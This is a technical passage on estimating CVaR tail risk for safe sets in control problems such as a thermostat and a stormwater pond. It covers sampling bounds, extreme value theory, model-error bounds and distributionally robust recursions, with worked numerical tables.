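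The thermostat's random shocks never exceed 0.5 °C, so the model leaves out events like a door left open on a hot day. The caps on water levels have a similar effect. In the pond model, a storm that would put the water 4 ft over the rim counts as 1.5 ft, and the sewer model of Chapman, Fauß and Smith stops at 2 ft. A cap is harmless if the water really can't rise further, for example because it spreads over the surrounding land. Otherwise it can make the tail average too low.

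### How many simulated runs reach the tail

Even if the model is right, a simulation contains few runs from the far tail. For the thermostat, Chapman and colleagues simulated 100,000 trajectories from each starting state, so the tail at α = 0.001 contains 100 of them. At α = 0.00005, the smallest level in the sewer study, it would contain only five. That study computed its sets by dynamic programming, so they have no sampling error, but a simulation used to check them would have some.

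At α = 0.00005, a simulation with 100,000 runs estimates the CVaR from only its five worst runs, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. If a 2 ft overflow has a probability of one in 100,000 and the water otherwise never overflows, the CVaR is 0.4 ft, but 37% of such simulations contain no overflow and give an estimate of zero.

Finite-sample bounds limit this error. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, quote one that Brown proved in 2007. If the cost has a continuous distribution between a and b, and Ĉ is the CVaR of n independent samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

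CVaR_α(Y) ≤ Ĉ + (b − a) · √( 5 · ln(3/δ) / (αn) ).

The product αn is the number of runs in the tail, so having a hundred times as many of them reduces the margin by a factor of ten. The table shows the margin for 100,000 runs, a range of 2 ft as in the sewer model, and 95% confidence. The last column is for a whole map of 3,111 starting levels. The designer divides δ by 3,111 to be 95% confident in all the levels together.

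| α | Runs in the tail | Margin for one starting state | Margin for 3,111 starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.13 ft | 0.22 ft |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.90 ft | 1.56 ft |
| 0.00005 | 5 | 4.05 ft | 6.97 ft |

A margin of 4.05 ft is useless when the overflow can't exceed 2 ft. A designer would need about 8 million runs at α = 0.001, and 164 million at α = 0.00005, to bring the margin for one state down to 0.1 ft.

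An overflow clipped at zero doesn't have a continuous distribution, but adding a tiny random number to each cost fixes this. In 2019, Chapman and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹² because their CVaR estimator also assumed a continuous distribution. Brown's bound would instead need noise with a fixed maximum.

The bound has to cover every distribution in the range, so the actual error is often much smaller. If the overflow beyond VaR is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2 ft, the standard error with 100 tail runs is about 0.03 ft. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) tightens the bound for costs between 0 and 1 by essentially replacing the range under the square root with the CVaR, which helps when the CVaR is far below the maximum.

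For costs without a maximum, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) assumes instead that the tail falls off at least exponentially. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a one-in-a-million flood is missing from about 90% of simulations with 100,000 runs and, without a limit on its height, could raise the CVaR by any amount.

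### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate very bad ones. Its usual method, peaks over threshold, keeps only the costs above a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. A negative ξ means that the cost has a maximum, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavier one. With τ = P(Y > u)/α, and for τ above 1, the fitted CVaR is

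CVaR_α(Y) ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · [ 1 + (τ^ξ − 1)/ξ ],

where ln τ replaces the fraction (τ^ξ − 1)/ξ if ξ = 0. The formula requires ξ < 1, because the tail average is infinite otherwise.

Suppose 5% of runs exceed u = 0.5 ft, σ is 0.2 ft, and the designer wants the CVaR at α = 0.001. Then τ = 50.

| Shape ξ | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.12 ft |
| 0 | 1.48 ft |
| 0.2 | 2.23 ft |
| 0.5 | 5.76 ft |

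If 1,000 runs yield 50 values above the threshold and the true shape parameter ξ is 0, the standard error of its maximum-likelihood estimate is about 0.14. Estimates of −0.2 and 0.2 are then both plausible, and the CVaR is twice as large with 0.2 as with −0.2.

The method assumes that the cost's distribution belongs to a maximum domain of attraction, which means that the largest of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed limiting distribution. The normal, exponential and Pareto distributions all meet this condition. Distributions with positive probability at their maximum do not, so the assumption fails for any pond model with a cap that the water can reach. Fitting a curve to simulated runs also cannot correct errors in the simulator, so the designer has to fit it to real measurements to learn about real storms.

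A high threshold leaves little data to fit, but the generalised Pareto distribution may fit the data badly if the threshold is low. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) corrects for the bias that arises because the data above the threshold follow this distribution only approximately.

Arsenault and colleagues tested their estimator at α = 0.01 on six known distributions, with 20 to 99 samples and 10,000 repetitions for each sample size. Their estimator had a lower average error than the ordinary estimator with few samples, but the ordinary estimator was better with enough samples.

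Their example with real data shows how little evidence there can be for an estimate of the tail. They used 20 monthly volumes of sewer overflow in Canada and treated them as independent, while acknowledging that climate trends could make this false. Only two of the volumes exceeded the threshold, and the estimated shape parameter ξ was 0.87. The factor 1/(1 − ξ) in the formula is therefore 7.7 and would nearly double if ξ were 0.93.

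Researchers have also used fitted tails to train controllers. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits a generalised Pareto tail to a critic's predicted distribution. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) minimises the fitted CVaR directly and repeatedly chooses the threshold during training with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. It changes one policy parameter at a time to measure the effect on the CVaR, which is impractical for a neural network.

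*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* removes this obstacle by differentiating the fitted formula with respect to all parameters at once. If no threshold passes the goodness-of-fit tests, the method uses the ordinary CVaR estimate instead. In the paper's financial hedging experiment, policies trained with the fitted tail behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal conditions and lost less in extreme scenarios, for every training sample size tried. Passing a goodness-of-fit test does not prove that the tail has the assumed shape, as the paper notes.

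### Wrong probabilities

CVaR offers some protection against a wrong model. By the reweighting formula, the true expected cost is at most the modelled CVaR if no run's true probability exceeds 1/α times its modelled probability. At α = 0.05, the model could underestimate the probability of the worst storms by a factor of 20 and the mean overflow would still be within the limit.

This protects only the mean. To protect the tail average, suppose that every run is at most κ times as likely in reality as in the model. The true CVaR at α allows an adversary to multiply the true probabilities by up to 1/α. Relative to the model, the combined factor is at most κ/α, and the new probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary could therefore have made the same change under the model's CVaR at level α/κ, which gives

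true CVaR_α(Y) ≤ modelled CVaR_{α/κ}(Y).

The inequality holds for every policy, so computing the safe set at α/κ gives an inner approximation of the true safe set at α.

In the two-step toy pond, the model gives a cloudburst a 1% chance in each step, and the CVaR of the total rise at α = 0.05 is 2.84 ft. If the true chance is 2%, with the extra 1% taken from the lightest rain, the true CVaR is 4.49 ft. A run with two cloudbursts is then four times as likely as in the model, and no other run's probability is understated by a larger factor, so κ = 4. The modelled CVaR at 0.05/4 = 0.0125 is 5.20 ft, which is above the true value. For r = 0.5 ft, the model's safe set contains the levels 0, 1 and 2, the true one contains 0 and 1, and the protected one, computed at 0.0125, contains only 0.

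The weakness is that κ applies to whole runs, so errors in individual steps multiply. If a certain runoff is 10% more likely than the model assumes in each of 48 steps, a run made up entirely of that runoff is 1.1^48, or about 97, times as likely as in the model. Protecting against this error at α = 0.05 then requires computing the safe set at an α of about 0.0005.

Errors about independence are far worse. If each storm in the 2019 pond really keeps one runoff value throughout, a storm with 16.65 cubic feet per second in all 48 steps has a probability of 12%. That is more than 10^42 times its probability in the model, a difference too large for any usable α to offset.

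### Events with zero probability

If the model assigns an event zero probability, multiplying by κ still gives zero. The inequality therefore applies only to true distributions that also assign the event zero probability.

Suppose the designer of the toy pond leaves out the cloudburst and raises the probability of the lightest rain from 89% to 90%. In this model the water can rise by at most 2 ft in total, so the modelled CVaR is at most 2 ft at every α. The true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.84 ft, and the modelled CVaR stays below that however small α is.

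To cover such events, a designer has to limit the model's error in a way that allows new outcomes. Three common ways are:

- **A limit on how far probability moves.** Suppose that moving probability by an average distance of at most d turns the modelled cost distribution into the true one. The smallest such d is the Wasserstein distance. For any s, the expected excess over s then rises by at most d, so by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula the true CVaR is at most the modelled CVaR plus d/α.
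- **A limit on the distribution function.** Suppose that for every cost level, the modelled probability of staying at or below it is at most ε too high, and that no cost exceeds b. Pariente and Indelman prove that for ε < α the true CVaR is at most (ε/α) · b + (1 − ε/α) · CVaR_{α−ε}, where the last term comes from the model. For ε ≥ α the bound is simply b.
- **The true mean μ and standard deviation σ.** These give the bound μ + σ · √((1 − α)/α) from the discussion of critics.

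The table applies these bounds to the toy pond when the model omits the cloudburst. The true values are d = 0.1 ft, ε just under 0.02, b = 10 ft, μ = 0.30 ft and σ = 0.81 ft.

| Basis of the calculation | CVaR of the rise, α = 0.05 | CVaR of the rise, α = 0.01 | Safe levels for α = 0.05, r = 0.5 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without cloudbursts | 1.20 ft | 2.00 ft | 0 to 4 |
| Distance d | 3.20 ft | 12.00 ft | 0 to 2 |
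| Distribution function, ε = 0.02 | 4.80 ft | 10.00 ft | 0 |
| True mean and standard deviation | 3.83 ft | 8.35 ft | 0 and 1 |
| True distribution | 2.84 ft | 5.25 ft | 0 to 2 |

The safe set computed from the faulty model includes levels 3 and 4, where the true tail averages are 0.84 and 1.84 ft. All three bounds exclude these levels, but this protection requires larger margins as α falls. At α = 0.01, the distance bound is larger than the 10 ft that the water can rise. At α = 0.001, an average error of a hundredth of a foot would add 10 ft.

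A designer who has never seen a cloudburst wouldn't know the true values of d, ε or σ either. If cloudbursts are left out of the model, its mean and standard deviation are 0.20 and 0.42 ft, which give a bound of 2.05 ft at α = 0.05, less than the true 2.84 ft.

With n independent observations, the designer can calculate ε at 95% confidence as √(ln(20)/(2n)). These observations could come from replaying recorded storms through a model of the tanks, using a policy chosen without looking at those storms. Reducing ε to 0.05 requires about 600 storms, or 60 years of records in a town with ten relevant storms a year. Even with 10,000 storms, the bound at α = 0.05 gives the maximum b a weight of 24%.

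### Planning for the worst distribution

A distributionally robust safe set includes protection against errors in the disturbance model. The designer specifies an ambiguity set A of disturbance distributions that might be true. A starting state is safe only if a single policy keeps the worst-case CVaR, which is the highest CVaR of G under any distribution in A, within the limit.

Insoon Yang developed a method of this kind for probabilistic safe sets in 2018. The controller tries to keep the system in K, while an adversary picks the disturbance distribution from the ambiguity set at each step. Yang later co-authored the 2021 paper on risk-sensitive safe sets, whose thermostat model comes partly from this work.

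The exact method with the running maximum z extends to worst-case CVaR in the same way. For a fixed s, the recursion becomes

J^s_t(x, z) = min over u of max over P in A of E_P[ J^s_{t+1}( f(x, u, w), max(g(x), z) ) ].

The resulting policy has an expected excess of at most J^s_0 for any distributions in A. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, its CVaR is then at most s + J^s_0/α. If this bound is at most r for some s, the starting state is safe for the whole ambiguity set.

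A well-chosen ambiguity set can be less conservative than lowering α. In the toy pond, suppose A contains every cloudburst probability up to 2%, with the difference again taken from the lightest rain. The worst case is 2% in both steps, which gives a CVaR of 4.49 ft. This is the true value in the earlier example, whereas computing at α/4 gives 5.20 ft.

The adversary may also choose a different distribution after heavy rain than after light rain. The recursion therefore covers storms in which heavy rain tends to persist, as long as the distribution of the next step's rain always lies in A. If each step's rain always matches the last, A has to include the distribution that gives the highest runoff probability 1, and the recursion becomes a worst-case calculation.

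A set based only on moments can be extremely conservative. The 2019 pond's runoff has a mean of 12.16 and a standard deviation of 1.79 cubic feet per second. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a runoff of 68.9 in 0.1% of steps and 12.1 in the rest. A single step at 68.9 would raise the pond by 0.73 ft, compared with 0.18 ft at the model's maximum runoff. Matching the skewness too would rule this distribution out, but the designer would have to trust a skewness estimated from one synthetic storm.

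The second definition of safe sets in the 2021 paper, which gives the adversary a separate allowance for each step, is already a robust limit on the mean total cost. Chapman and colleagues describe its risk measure as a distributionally robust expectation. With the thermostat's 12 steps and α = 0.05, the definition covers any true model in which no outcome of a step is more than 28% likelier than assumed. It also works by multiplying modelled probabilities, so it does not protect against a disturbance that the model leaves out.
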